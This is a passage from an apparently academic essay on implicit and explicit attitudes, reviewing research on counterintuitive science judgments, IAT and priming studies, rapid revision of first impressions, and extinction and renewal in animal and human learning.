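|---|---|---|
| The moon revolves around the Earth | True | True |
| The sun revolves around the moon | False | False |
| The sun revolves around the Earth | True | False |
| The Earth revolves around the sun | False | True |

Students were less accurate on the counterintuitive statements in all ten topics. They got 90 per cent of the intuitive statements about fractions right but 74 per cent of the counterintuitive ones. For evolution the figures were 72 and 47 per cent. Students also took 0.1 to 0.6 seconds longer on the counterintuitive statements, depending on the topic. The delay was still reliable in nine of the ten topics when the researchers counted only correct answers.

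Shtulman and Valcarcel's 2012 version used the same number of statements with 150 students, according to Scientific American. In a passage that Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* quotes, Shtulman concludes that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions". Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler say something very similar about attitudes.

Some of the students may never have replaced their intuitions, though. Guessing between two answers would give a score of about 47 per cent, so many of them probably didn't understand evolution well enough to have changed their minds about it. Fractions are a better test, because most of the answers on that topic were right and the delay was the longest of all.

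The counterintuitive statements may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to childhood beliefs. Hardly anyone needs to think about whether steel is denser than foam. To judge that cold pennies are denser than hot ones, a person has to remember that metal shrinks as it cools, which would take time even for someone who never had a wrong idea about density. Shtulman and Valcarcel matched the statements for length and the kind of relation they described, but statements matched in this way can still differ in familiarity.

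One of their results might have helped here. They expected more interference from ideas that people give up later in life. They report an average delay of 507 milliseconds for topics that students usually master after age ten, against 375 milliseconds for topics mastered earlier. But the response times they list for individual topics give an average delay of only about 300 milliseconds for the later group, which would reverse the finding.

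Later studies looked at whether the delay disappears with expertise or instruction. *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) reviews several that found the delay in professional scientists. Biology professors were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as alive than at classifying animals. Shtulman and Young point out that a biologist who studies processes inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else, so the professors' expertise may not have given them much relevant practice. Shtulman and Harrington compared 104 adults with an average age of about 20 with 48 with an average age of 65, and concluded that intuitive theories last more than four decades after people learn the science.

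Shtulman and Young tried to reduce the conflict in their own experiments. They gave 138 students a tutorial that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions, and tested them before and after on statements such as "bubbles have weight". The tutorial made students more accurate on counterintuitive statements but no faster. In another experiment, with 100 students, scientific diagrams shown between statements led to more correct answers than everyday photographs did, but not to faster ones.

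Shtulman and Young reasoned that if students had gone straight to the scientific answer, they would have become faster as well. Since they didn't, the intuition was probably still coming to mind, and the students had become better at rejecting it. This is plausible, but people also need time to recall and apply something they have just learned, which could produce the same result.

Evidence from people with Alzheimer's disease is harder to explain by slow retrieval. Lombrozo and colleagues found that some patients, even with plenty of time to answer, accept explanations that young children like but other adults of the same age reject, such as that trees exist to give animals shade. Slow retrieval alone would make patients late or uncertain in answering, but it would not make them choose the childhood answer.

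That answer could still be a new one. The sun appears to cross the sky and the ground feels still, so someone who had forgotten all their astronomy might conclude again that the sun goes round the Earth. A childhood idea can therefore return without having stayed in memory. But if all the dogs the woman meets are friendly, they give her no reason to form her dislike of dogs again, so a hurried negative answer would be better evidence that she still has the old dislike.

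### Behaviour that people do not control

Wilson and colleagues also claimed that implicit attitudes influence behaviour that people cannot control or don't think to control. Olson and Fazio describe a study by Dovidio and colleagues that fits this claim. Participants filled in a questionnaire about race and took a priming test, then talked with a Black person and a White person who were both working with the researchers. The questionnaire predicted how much participants said they liked each person, while the priming test predicted how much participants blinked and made eye contact.

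People who live together cannot monitor their behaviour all the time, so Towles-Schwen and Fazio studied roommates at Indiana University, which randomly assigned roommates to new students who had not requested anyone. In their first study, 28 per cent of pairs with one Black and one White student had split up by the end of the first semester, compared with 9 per cent of pairs of White students. In the second, the White students in mixed pairs took a priming test early in the semester. These pairs stayed together for between 24 and 252 days, and the more favourable the White student's automatic reactions to Black faces, the longer the pair lasted. The White students' motivation to control prejudice was unrelated to how long the pair lasted.

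Olson and Fazio take this to mean that good intentions are not enough when people share a small room for months. But moving out is a deliberate act that a student can consider for weeks, and either roommate could have made the decision. The study shows that automatic reactions predict an important outcome, but not that they work only through unguarded behaviour. It also does not show whether any of the students once had a different attitude.

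Implicit measures can predict careful judgments too. In two other studies that Olson and Fazio review, White participants rated an essay supposedly by a Black student, or compared a Black and a White applicant for a volunteer position. Although they were under no time pressure, their priming scores predicted their ratings, even among those motivated to avoid prejudice. Olson and Fazio suspect that participants had so much else to consider that they never thought race might be affecting their ratings. This fits Wilson's claim, which includes responses that people could control but don't recognise as expressing an attitude.

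A more direct test is whether the same behaviour follows a different evaluation when people are tired. Hofmann, Rauch and Gawronski had people watch a dramatic film scene and told some of them to hide their emotions. Afterwards, everyone could eat candy in a supposed product test. Those who had hidden their emotions ate in line with their IAT scores for candy, while the others ate in line with their dieting standards.

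The dual-attitude model predicts this pattern, but a single liking for candy that people restrain when they can would also produce it. The candy study also depends on the idea that self-control uses up a limited resource, known as ego depletion. Later evidence for this idea has been weak. In 2016, a project led by Hagger and Chatzisarantis tried to reproduce a standard depletion effect in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero. The laboratories used a different tiring task from the candy study, so the candy result could still be sound, but it needs its own replication.

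Single studies like these are often small, so meta-analyses better show how well implicit scores predict behaviour. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2019), by Kurdi and colleagues, combined 217 research reports with 36,071 participants. Implicit and explicit measures both predicted behaviour towards other groups, but weakly. When the researchers considered them together, the coefficient was .14 for implicit measures and .11 for explicit ones, on a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction. The results varied widely with the quality of the method. The average correlation was .37 in 13 studies that, among other strengths, used a standard IAT and measured behaviour closely matched to its subject, compared with .02 in six studies that lacked these features.

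Kurdi and colleagues also compared behaviour that is easy to control with behaviour that is not. Implicit scores predicted both equally well. This counts against the simple version of the claim that implicit evaluations guide what people do without thinking and explicit evaluations guide the rest. Whether people notice an attitude's influence could still matter, since they may leave even easily controlled behaviour unchecked if they don't see how the attitude could affect it.

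If implicit evaluations cause behaviour, rather than just correlate with it, changing them should change what people do. Forscher and colleagues tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019), which covered 492 studies and 87,418 participants. Most procedures changed implicit scores by less than 0.3 standard deviations and had a trivial effect on behaviour. The changes in implicit scores did not account for the changes in behaviour.

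That result is less damaging than it looks. If an implicit score shifts by 0.3 standard deviations and behaviour follows it with a coefficient of .14, behaviour should shift by

0.3 × 0.14 = 0.04

standard deviations, which is too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. Most of the procedures also lasted for a single session. So the meta-analysis does not show that implicit evaluations have no effect on behaviour, but it provides no support for the idea that they do. Forscher and colleagues also found that taxing people's mental resources was among the more effective ways to change implicit scores. This is one more sign that the scores reflect more than automatic reactions, which should not depend on how much attention a person has to spare.

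### Sexual arousal and condoms

Wolfs, Bos and colleagues (2018), in *Sexual Arousal and Implicit and Explicit Determinants of Condom Use Intentions*, used sexual arousal in place of a memory task. Twenty-seven heterosexual male students each watched an erotic film and a nature documentary. After each film, the men imagined going home with a woman they had met in a bar. They rated how wise, pleasant and easy it would be to use a condom, and how much they trusted themselves to use one even if she would rather not. They also took two IATs about sex with and without a condom. One measured liking with good and bad words, and the other measured wanting with words such as "crave" and "avoid".

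The researchers assumed that arousal uses up working memory, which people need to keep several things in mind at once. They therefore expected arousal to strengthen the link between implicit attitudes and intentions and to weaken the link between explicit attitudes and intentions. The first prediction held for implicit liking but not for implicit wanting. Implicit liking was related to the men's intentions only when they were aroused (p = .022). The second prediction did not hold, as explicit attitudes predicted intentions just as well after the erotic film as after the documentary.

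If arousal had left the men unable to retrieve their considered attitudes, those attitudes should have lost some of their influence. Wolfs and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small to detect this. They did not measure working memory, and the men's physical arousal had faded by the time they took the IATs. The evidence for the positive result is also weak. The researchers tested four interactions with arousal in two analyses, and if the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one result this strong by luck would be about one in twelve.

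The men's ratings suggest an explanation that involves no hidden attitude. After the documentary, they rated how wise it would be to use a condom at about 83 out of 100, but how pleasant it would be at only 34. They could report both views openly, and arousal may have made them care more about pleasure. The researchers also didn't try to change anyone's attitude, so even a strong effect of implicit liking would not have shown that an old evaluation had returned.

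## Experiments in which the old evaluation was reversed

Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler expected implicit attitudes to change slowly, as old habits do. Since 2015, psychologists have repeatedly reversed people's scores on implicit measures in one session, sometimes with one sentence. *When and How Implicit First Impressions Can Be Updated*, a 2019 review, lists three kinds of information that can change implicit impressions quickly: diagnostic information, which people take to reveal what someone is really like; especially believable information; and information that gives earlier events a new meaning. The experiments are strong evidence against slow change as a general rule, but a reversed score is not enough to show that the old evaluation is gone.

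### One revealing act

Rydell's group had found that implicit evaluations of Bob changed roughly in proportion to the amount of opposing information. In *He Did What?* (2015), Jeremy Cone and Melissa Ferguson gave participants 100 pieces of information that made Bob seem a good man, and then told them that he had recently mutilated a small, defenceless animal. Learning of that one act changed participants' implicit evaluations of Bob from significantly positive to significantly negative, according to Cone and Calanchini's *A Process Dissociation Model of Implicit Rapid Revision* (2021).

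A simple average of everything people had learned could not have moved so far. If each good act counts as +1 and the bad one as −1, the average falls only from 1 to

(100 − 1) / 101 = 0.98

The bad act would need more than 100 times the weight of a good one to bring Bob's score below zero. That could be reasonable, since few people would leave their cat with a man who tortures animals just because he is generous to his friends. But on this calculation, all 100 good acts still count in Bob's favour after his score turns negative.

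People seem to need a reason to think that the act reflects the person's character before their evaluation reverses. The horror of the act is not enough. Kurdi and Banaji (2022) note in *Implicit Person Memory* that the reversal does not occur when the person has only an incidental connection with something terrible. Psychologist Thomas Mann adds in *Can we undo our first impressions*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), that participants' beliefs about how diagnostic the act was of character predicted how much their implicit evaluations changed.

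Good impressions are easier to change than bad ones. In *Revising mental representations of faces based on new diagnostic information*, Klein, Hutchings and Todd (2021) taught 285 students that a man called Robert was either good or bad, then gave some of them one fact that contradicted this. Students who had thought well of Robert learned that he had been convicted of child molestation, and their ratings of his traits fell by 2.42 points on a seven-point scale. Students who had thought badly of him learned that he had donated a kidney to a child he had never met, and their ratings rose by only 0.91 points.

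Those were explicit ratings, but Cone and Ferguson had found the same asymmetry in implicit evaluations. They failed to reverse a bad implicit impression at once. The woman who used to dislike dogs has changed her mind in this harder direction, from bad to good, so we can infer little about her from the fact that people came to dislike Bob.

### New facts that change the meaning of old ones

Mann and Ferguson (2015), in *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, found a way to reverse a bad impression. In seven experiments, participants read about Francis West, who broke into his neighbours' homes. *The secret to overturning negative first impressions* (Fradera, 2015) describes a version in which 200 participants read the story over 26 screens, each with a mugshot of West. In the story, he flung water on a laptop and took "precious things". Participants came to dislike him on both explicit and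 implicit measures.

Some participants then learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were the neighbours' children. West's score went from negative to positive on more than one implicit measure. Participants who never heard about the fire showed no such reversal.

Mann and Ferguson also tested whether any good deed would have the same effect. Some participants learned instead that West had jumped in front of a subway train to rescue a baby. People in a pilot test had rated this as just as good as saving children from a fire, but it changed implicit evaluations much less and did not reverse them. The subway rescue leaves the burglary unexplained, while the fire turns it into a rescue and makes even the water on the laptop look like an attempt to put out flames.

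Participants who said that the new details had changed the meaning of the story showed more change in their implicit evaluations, even after accounting for how carefully they had thought about the details in general. For the woman, the equivalent would be learning from her mother that the spaniel bit her while dragging her out of the path of a car.

Experiment 3 tested how much attention this kind of revision takes. Some participants had to remember an eight-digit number while they learned about the fire. Fradera reports that their stated opinion of West became favourable, but their implicit evaluation of him stayed negative. Mann and Ferguson concluded that the revision needs at least moderate cognitive resources.

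This is load while learning, which kept the woman in the earlier newspaper example from changing her mind at all. The people who read about West did change their minds explicitly. Perhaps they had enough attention to register that he was a hero, but not enough to reinterpret each of the break-ins. If so, people who change their opinion while distracted may be especially likely to end up with dual attitudes. But Kurdi and Banaji say that the few studies to vary people's mental resources during learning have had conflicting results.

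In Experiment 6, people still showed the revised evaluation of West three days later, so it was not just a passing good mood after a surprising ending.

Part of a first impression may survive even when the evaluation is reversed. In *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors*, Korkmaz and Ferguson (2022) report two experiments on impressions of people who do harm to save someone. Reinterpreting what such a person had done reversed implicit evaluations, but the person remained associated with threat. In *Likeable, Yet Still Harmful*, Korkmaz (2023) interprets this kind of result as a lingering first impression. It could also be a sensible conclusion from the new facts. The person is still willing to hurt somebody for a good cause, so people can both like him and be wary of him without holding on to anything they have rejected.

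### Faces paired with screams

People learned about Bob and West from written descriptions, which may be why another description could change their evaluations. Strict dual-system theories predict that an implicit evaluation formed through repeated pairings will be harder to change this way. A study by Hu and colleagues gave this prediction some support. Ten pairings with pleasant or unpleasant images created an implicit evaluation, and ten opposite pairings reversed it. Telling people that the opposite pairings were about to happen reversed only their explicit evaluations.

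Mann, Kurdi and Banaji (2019), in *How effectively can implicit evaluations be updated?*, made the test harder by using human screams in four experiments with 2,124 people in total. Participants saw one man's face ten times, each time with a 1.75-second scream, and another man's face ten times in silence. They then read a few sentences. In the first experiment, some read that the man paired with the screams had run into a burning house to save a baby, some read that he often took the bus, and some read about otters. In the second, he was described as either a counsellor who had devoted his life to helping victims of violence, which explained the screams, or a vet who helped mistreated animals, which didn't.

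The table gives the average IAT scores. A negative score means that participants preferred the other man.

| What participants read | After the screams | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| He takes the bus, or facts about otters | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| He saved a baby from a fire | −0.18 | +0.04 |
| He helps victims of violence, or animals | −0.23 | +0.05 |

People get milder scores the second time they take an IAT, as the first row shows. The score moved by 0.22 among people who read about the fire and by 0.10 among those who read about buses or otters, so nearly half of the 0.22 change would probably have happened even if they hadn't read about the fire. The rest of the change is still good evidence that a few sentences can undo an evaluation formed by unpleasant experience.

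The counsellor and the vet did equally well, whereas West's rescue on the subway had done much less than his rescue in the fire. Mann and colleagues suggest that pairings may be weaker evidence than behaviour. People learn little about a man from a scream that happens to accompany his face, so they can set it aside without an explanation, which is much harder to do when he has broken into houses.

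In the third experiment, everyone read about the counsellor or the vet, and 433 people came back about 23 hours later. Their scores had not reverted, and the average over the two days was +0.08. But nobody read neutral facts, so the experiment does not show whether the dislike would have lasted a day if nothing had opposed it. If it would have faded overnight anyway, the stable scores are only weak evidence that the sentences that replaced it had a lasting effect.

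### Why the earlier participants did not reverse

The fourth experiment, with 400 people, compared the method of Gregg and colleagues with the new one. Some participants read about the fire and some about the bus. The rest had to suppose that the man with the screams had never appeared with them, and that the other man always had. The fire story improved IAT scores by about half a standard deviation compared with the bus story. Supposing had no detectable effect on IAT scores, but it changed explicit ratings. The Yale students who supposed that they had learned everything the wrong way round had shown the same pattern.

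Mann and colleagues offer two explanations. People may draw only weak conclusions from something they know to be hypothetical. Or they may work out the conclusion when asked for a rating but never store "he is good" in a form that a fast test can pick up. To test the second idea, the researchers suggest asking people to picture the man in silence and the other man with screams.

Supposing can still create an implicit preference, as it did in Gregg's first experiment, and neither explanation denies this. It seems to work only when there is no earlier evaluation to oppose it, as we would expect if a weak new evaluation were competing with a stronger old one.

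The "unlearn" group in Würzburg had more than a hypothetical instruction, yet their IAT scores still did not reverse. But the sequel they read, in which the aggressors reformed, resembles West's rescue on the subway more than his rescue in the fire. It left unexplained the massacre, which is about as diagnostic as an act can be. A sequel revealing that the supposed victims had staged the massacre would have been a better test of whether the preference could reverse.

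### A changed evaluation or better control

People's scores might reverse even if the old evaluation hasn't changed. Someone who now thinks Bob is a terrible person could still briefly feel some liking on seeing his face, and suppress it before it affects the answer. Cone and Calanchini tried to distinguish suppression from a real change in the evaluation by analysing which errors people make.

Suppose a participant in an IAT sees Bob's photograph when "Bob" shares a key with "bad". If the photograph arouses liking, that liking draws them to the key for "good", which is wrong. They avoid the error only if they have worked out the right key and resist the pull of the wrong one. When "Bob" shares a key with "good", the same liking draws them to the right key, so it prevents errors.

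The Quad model, which Cone and Calanchini used for the IAT, turns this into four probabilities. Activation (A) is the chance that the liking comes to mind, and detection (D) is the chance that the person works out the right key. Overcoming bias (O) is the chance that they resist the liking when it conflicts with that key. Guessing covers the remaining cases. If guesses are right half the time, the error rates for Bob's photograph are

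- with "good" on Bob's key: (1 − A)(1 − D) / 2
- with "bad" on Bob's key: A(1 − D) + AD(1 − O) + (1 − A)(1 − D) / 2

The table applies these formulas to three imaginary people who all detect the right key 90 per cent of the time.

| | Errors with "good" on Bob's key | Errors with "bad" on Bob's key |
|---|---|---|
| Likes Bob and resists half the time (A = 0.2, O = 0.5) | 4% | 15% |
| No longer likes Bob (A = 0) | 5% | 5% |
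| Likes Bob but always resists (A = 0.2, O = 1) | 4% | 6% |

The third person still makes a few more errors in the second column because resisting the liking helps only when they know which key is right. When they lose track of the keys, they answer according to the liking. The last two rows differ by one percentage point in each column, so researchers need a great many responses to tell them apart.

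Cone and Calanchini analysed 42,000 responses from 350 people, about 6 per cent of which were errors. Everyone first learned good things about Bob. Some then learned that he had been convicted of child molestation, and others that he had bought a soda. Positive feelings about Bob came to mind less often in the conviction group (A = 0.001, against 0.014 in the soda group). The two groups did not differ in how well they overcame bias. The conviction group was slightly worse at detecting the right key for good and bad words, which would not help them hide a liking for Bob.

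This is weak evidence that the evaluation changed. The estimates of activation are tiny, and the plausible range for the difference between them, 0.0002 to 0.060, only just excludes zero. People in both groups also resisted the wrong key more than 97 per cent of the time, so there was almost no room for control to improve.

The conviction also did not reverse the IAT score, which was 0.53 among people who heard about the soda and 0.16 among those who heard about the crime. Some or all of the remaining 0.16 could come from the order of the blocks, because every participant did the ones that paired Bob with good words first. The score therefore may not mean that people still slightly preferred a child molester to strangers. The order does not explain the difference between the groups.

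In the other two experiments, which used the AMP, the scores did reverse. The first had 224 participants, who at first called 59 per cent of the pictographs pleasant after seeing Bob's face and 52 per cent after seeing strangers' faces. After they learned that Bob had mutilated an animal, the figures were 42 per cent for Bob and 61 per cent for strangers. The second experiment, with 459 participants and a man called Kevin, produced a similar result.

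For the AMP, Cone and Calanchini used a model in which each answer depends either on the feeling the face arouses or on the pictograph itself. Control means judging the pictograph and ignoring the face. In both experiments, the feeling towards Bob or Kevin became less pleasant, while control did not change. Control had plenty of room to improve on this task, because answers depended on the face about 98 per cent of the time or more.

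Better control of this kind could not have reversed the scores, because someone who ignored the faces completely would give the same answers after Bob as after a stranger. A reversal requires people either to feel differently about Bob or to deliberately overcorrect. The AMP experiments are therefore better evidence than the IAT experiment that people were not just holding back an unchanged liking for Bob.

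### Erased or outweighed

The old evaluation could survive even if better control is ruled out. The models estimate the overall feeling that a face arouses, which may be the sum of an old liking and a stronger new disgust. After people learned what Bob and Kevin had done, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.47 (0.5 is neutral), and neither differed reliably from neutral. Part of each reversal came from people becoming more favourable to strangers. One might expect a man who abused his niece to arouse something worse than indifference, so some of the old liking could still be offsetting the disgust. The AMP might also be too insensitive to measure how much people loathe him.

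The scream experiments leave the same uncertainty. When Mann and colleagues pooled everyone who had just read something good about the man, the average score was +0.04. This was reliably above zero in a sample of about 1,500, but a man who rescues babies or devotes his life to others scored barely higher than a stranger about whom people knew nothing. If people who had never heard the screams would score +0.25 after reading the same sentences, the screams would still be lowering the score by 0.21, as much as they did before anyone read about his good deeds. The experiments had no such comparison group, so the remaining effect of the screams could be anything from zero to the full original amount.

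Mann writes in an article for SPSP that a new impression might overshadow an old one that remains in memory. Kurdi and Banaji point out that researchers on animal learning and human memory commonly make the similar assumption that contradictory information usually creates a new memory trace, which competes with the old one.

The old evaluation might also really disappear. Kurdi and Banaji suggest that people could store the details about someone for their explicit evaluations but only a total for their implicit one. If a colleague's warmth, competence and looks add up to a mildly good impression, the implicit evaluation would consist only of that overall impression. A new total would then overwrite the previous one, so someone who remembered everything West had seemed to do might have no implicit dislike of him left. They present this as an idea for further research, and so far the initial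 evidence for it comes mainly from studies that were not about people.

Changing the order in which people learn the facts would help to show whether the new evaluation erases the old one or outweighs it. One group could hear the screams first and then learn that the man is a counsellor who helps the people screaming. A second group could learn about his work first and then hear the same screams. Both groups would end up with the same facts, but only the first would have had a reason to dislike him. To check this, researchers would need to give some members of each group an early IAT. If the first group later scored lower, the difference would be a trace of the old dislike. This is a strict test because the first group heard the good news last, and recent information might count for more.

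Equal scores would not prove that the dislike had gone, since it might be too weak to show. The researchers could then play both groups a few more screams without any explanation. If the first group came to dislike the man after two screams and the second needed six, some of the first learning must have remained. They could also repeat the IAT weeks later or in a different setting, since the new evaluation might then come to mind less easily than the old one.

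## Return of an old evaluation with time or a change of setting

An evaluation that someone overrides and never uses again might fade, or it might stay in memory and return when the new evaluation fails to come to mind. Testing people minutes after they change their minds cannot show which happens. Animal learning researchers have studied the same question for decades, because they can retest a rat a month after it stops showing fear, or in a different cage.

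### Extinguished fear in animals

If a tone repeatedly comes just before a foot shock, a rat learns to fear the tone. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock, the fear disappears, which psychologists call extinction. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers now widely accept that extinction does not erase the original learning. The simple rule for model-free learning, like many classical theories, predicts that it does. Under that rule, a fear of 1 that halves with each harmless tone would be about 0.001 after ten tones, much the same as in a rat that had never learned to fear the tone.

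Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, describes four ways in which an extinguished response comes back.

| Name | What brings the fear back | Why erasure does not explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Leaving the place where extinction happened | A new place teaches the rat nothing about the tone |
| Spontaneous recovery | The passage of time | The rat has heard no tones and had no shocks since |
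| Reinstatement | A few shocks without the tone | The rat has no new evidence that the tone predicts shock |
| Rapid relearning | New pairings of tone and shock | The rat should need as many pairings as it did the first time |

In the most common renewal experiment, a rat learns to fear a tone in chamber A, loses the fear in chamber B, and fears the tone again when it hears it back in A (ABA renewal). This can't be only because chamber A is itself frightening, since the fear also returns, less strongly, in a third chamber (ABC renewal). It can also return when the rat learns and loses the fear in one chamber and then hears the tone in another (AAB renewal), although this is harder to detect. Leaving the place where the fear disappeared is therefore enough to bring some of it back.

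More extinction does not reliably prevent this. Bouton and Swartzentruber gave animals eight pairings with shock and then 84 trials without it. The fear was gone after about 20 of those trials, yet it returned in the original chamber. Dilution, which could account for the slow change in people's evaluations of Bob, cannot account for this. If the fear had simply followed the share of trials that ended in a shock, it would have fallen to

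8 / (8 + 84) = 0.09

of its full strength, and it would have been equally weak in every chamber.

Bouton concludes that during extinction the animal learns a second thing about the tone and recalls it mainly in the setting where it learned it. He compares the tone to the word "Fire!", which people react to differently in a cinema and at a shooting range. What the animal learned first is less tied to its setting. In an experiment by Crombag and Shaham, rats learned to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, then had 20 sessions in which pressing produced nothing. Rats that had these sessions in a new chamber pressed as much as the others and stopped just as quickly, so the original learning had carried over to the new chamber. When all the rats returned to the first chamber, those that had stopped pressing elsewhere started again at roughly the same rate as when extinction began.

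Time may work as a gradual change of setting. Pavlov discovered spontaneous recovery. In Bouton's laboratory, the response on the first test after a delay could be as strong as at the end of the original training. Cody Brooks showed that a brief cue from the extinction sessions, given just before the test, reduces both spontaneous recovery and renewal. This suggests that in both cases the animal has failed to recall the extinction.

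A rat's general fear after a shock contributes to reinstatement, because in most experiments the shocks have an effect only if the rat receives them in the chamber where it will hear the tone again. But this fear is much less likely to increase an animal's response to a signal that has not gone through extinction, so it doesn't simply add to every response, as it would if the rat were just afraid of everything.

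Relearning is harder to interpret. Rabbits relearned an extinguished eye-blink response faster than they learned one to a new signal, which is evidence that something remained in memory. In fear conditioning, however, relearning can be slower than the original learning even when other tests confirm that the original learning has survived, so slow relearning is not evidence that it was lost. Bouton explains the slowness by proposing that the animal keeps recalling that the signal is harmless.

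A person who changes their mind usually gains a new evaluation, whereas a rat in extinction only stops getting shocks. Counterconditioning is a closer parallel because the rat first learns that a tone predicts shock and then that it predicts food. Its fear of the tone gives way to a response to food, but a few shocks without the tone can still bring the fear back. In reversal learning, two signals swap the outcomes they predict. *Role Played by the Passage of Time in Reversal Learning* says it is generally accepted that animals both learn the new outcomes and inhibit what they learned before.

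The old response does not always return. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, some mice explored an unfamiliar arena for five minutes, two hours before a session that combined a reminder of a 30-day-old fear with extinction. These mice showed no renewal, reinstatement or spontaneous recovery. The groups in the main experiment were small, with nine or ten mice each. The procedure might have weakened the fear memory, or it might have made the extinction so easy to recall that the fear did not show.

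### Bob on coloured backgrounds

In 2009 Robert Rydell and Bertram Gawronski looked for renewal in people's impressions of a man. Participants learned either good or bad things about him on a screen with one background colour, such as yellow, and then learned the opposite on another, such as blue. An AMP then measured their evaluations of him with his photograph on the first background, the second, or an unfamiliar one. Their evaluations followed the newer information only on the second background, and still followed what they had learned first on the other two.

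If attitudes toward dogs work the same way, the woman who learned to like dogs at her neighbour's house might be at ease with them there, but still lean away from a dog in the street where the spaniel bit her. She might do the same in a city she is visiting for the first time, where nothing bad has happened to her.

Gawronski, Rydell, Vervliet and De Houwer proposed an explanation in *Generalization versus contextualization in automatic evaluation* (2010). In their account, people pay little attention to the setting when they form a first impression, so they store the impression without it. Contradictory information surprises them, so they notice the setting and store it with the new information. The new evaluation then comes to mind in that setting, and the old one everywhere else.

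Gawronski, Rydell and colleagues review several tests of this explanation in *Contextualized Attitude Change*. In one, participants read 30 statements about a person on backgrounds of different colours. The first 20 were all favourable or all unfavourable, and the 21st either fitted them or contradicted them. In a surprise memory test, participants identified the colour behind the 21st statement better than chance if it had contradicted the earlier ones, but no better than chance if it had fitted them. So participants seem to notice more of their surroundings, even a background colour, when something surprises them.

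The 2010 experiments were designed to control this attention. Before learning about Bob, some participants learned about another man, Jim, whose good and bad behaviour always appeared on different colours. This was meant to teach them that colour mattered. When Bob later appeared on an unfamiliar background, their evaluations of him were roughly neutral, as expected if they had stored each impression with its background. In another experiment, the contradictory information about Bob appeared on several colours instead of one. Evaluations were neutral on every background, and renewal disappeared. A final experiment used the same background for both sets of information, and the first impression still returned on a new one. This is the human version of AAB renewal, and it means the first impression can return without people thinking that Bob behaves differently on a particular background.

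Participants might have come to dislike the blue background because they had read so many bad things on it. To test this, Gawronski's group had participants learn about two people at once. On the second background, the person who had seemed good turned out bad and vice versa, so that colour appeared equally often with good and bad information. Renewal still occurred. A later meta-analysis found larger effects in studies with only one person, so liking or disliking the background probably adds to renewal but isn't necessary for it.

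That meta-analysis, by Gawronski, Hu and colleagues in *Generalization Versus Contextualization in Automatic Evaluation Revisited*, included successful and failed studies from the researchers' own laboratories. Evaluations on the first and second backgrounds differed by an average of 0.25 standard deviations across 30 studies with 3,142 people. Evaluations on an unfamiliar background and the second one differed by 0.17 across 27 studies with 2,930 people. Both differences are reliable but small. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.25 means the two distributions overlap by about 90 per cent. A difference between settings could also arise if people disliked Bob a little less on yellow than on blue, without going back to liking him.

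The meta-analysis also raises a problem for the attention explanation. Drawing people's attention to the setting during the first lesson should reduce renewal on unfamiliar backgrounds, as it did in the experiment with Jim. But across all the studies, renewal was if anything larger when researchers did this. Other differences between the studies might account for this result, but for now the evidence that renewal happens is stronger than the evidence that attention causes it.

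Evaluations can also vary with the setting when nobody has changed their mind. Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink (2016), in *Context Dependency at Recall*, taught 129 students about a man called Mike, shown on a plain white background. Some learned that he was clever but unathletic, and others that he was athletic but not clever. The two groups' priming scores did not differ reliably when Mike appeared on white, but when he appeared in a classroom, those who knew him as clever evaluated him more favourably, by about 76 milliseconds. The classroom had not been part of what they learned, so it probably just brought his intelligence to mind.

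The woman's reaction could vary for the same reason. A narrow alley might remind her how strong dogs are, and a beach how playful they are, even if she has always known both. Plain colours make it less likely that the setting merely brings relevant facts to mind, because yellow has nothing to do with whether Bob is kind. But they are also much simpler than a street or an office. Gawronski's group later used photographs of real places. The newer evaluation came to mind in places that looked like the one where participants had learned it or were the same kind of place, and the older one came to mind in other places.

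Renewal in people may not be the same process as renewal in rats. Gawronski and colleagues mention preliminary studies in which they paired neutral pictures with pleasant or unpleasant ones and then reversed the pairings. This procedure is closer to animal conditioning than reading about Bob is, yet the reversal held on every background. Renewal also may not be limited to fast responses. Klein and Ratliff found it when participants had unlimited time to evaluate someone. If the newer attitude only needed time and effort to retrieve, as Wilson's group supposed, those participants should have been able to retrieve it on any background.

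### Changes that hold in every setting

In *A Second Chance for First Impressions?* (2017), Skylar Brannon and Gawronski tested whether new evaluations always depend on the setting. If they did, a person who learned in one place that Francis West had been rescuing children might go back to disliking him elsewhere. They combined the coloured backgrounds with two methods that change implicit evaluations quickly: giving earlier behaviour a new meaning and revealing one highly diagnostic fact. With both methods, the new evaluation held on every background.

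They had expected this for the new meaning. Learning that the houses were on fire explains the break-ins, so people don't have to store a surprising exception alongside their first impression. But the result for the diagnostic fact contradicted their prediction. They had reasoned that if a man who has seemed kind does something monstrous, people will be very surprised, notice their surroundings and limit the new evaluation to that setting.

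Gawronski and colleagues suggest two reasons why they didn't. A shocking fact might take up so much attention that people have none left for the background. Or people might conclude that the act reveals the man's character, which stays the same in every setting. The second explanation would also fit the experiment in which information on several backgrounds eliminated renewal, since someone who behaves badly in many places probably has a bad character. But it must also assume that a judgment about character somehow undoes the link people have just formed with the background, because they notice the setting as soon as something surprises them.

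A new evaluation that holds on every background could still have an older one beneath it. In animals, renewal shows that the first learning survived, but the absence of renewal might mean only that the second learning is easy to recall everywhere. Still, the results suggest that these two kinds of change are less likely than others to reverse in a new setting.

### When a correction fades before the evaluation

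In the metacognitive model, an old evaluation can also return because the "false" tag on it fades faster than the evaluation itself. The person then begins to accept the evaluation again without learning anything new. This is one explanation of the sleeper effect, in which a message that people at first discounted becomes more persuasive later.

The same could happen to the woman's old dislike. Suppose that her "good" and "bad" links to dogs both lose half their strength in a year, while the tag on the "bad" link loses half its strength every three months. Her considered answer is the good link minus whatever part of the bad link the tag no longer cancels:

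considered answer = good − bad × (1 − tag)

The fast measure is still good minus bad. The numbers are invented, and she has nothing to do with dogs during the year.

| Months | Good link | Bad link | Tag | Fast measure | Considered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.30 | +0.50 |
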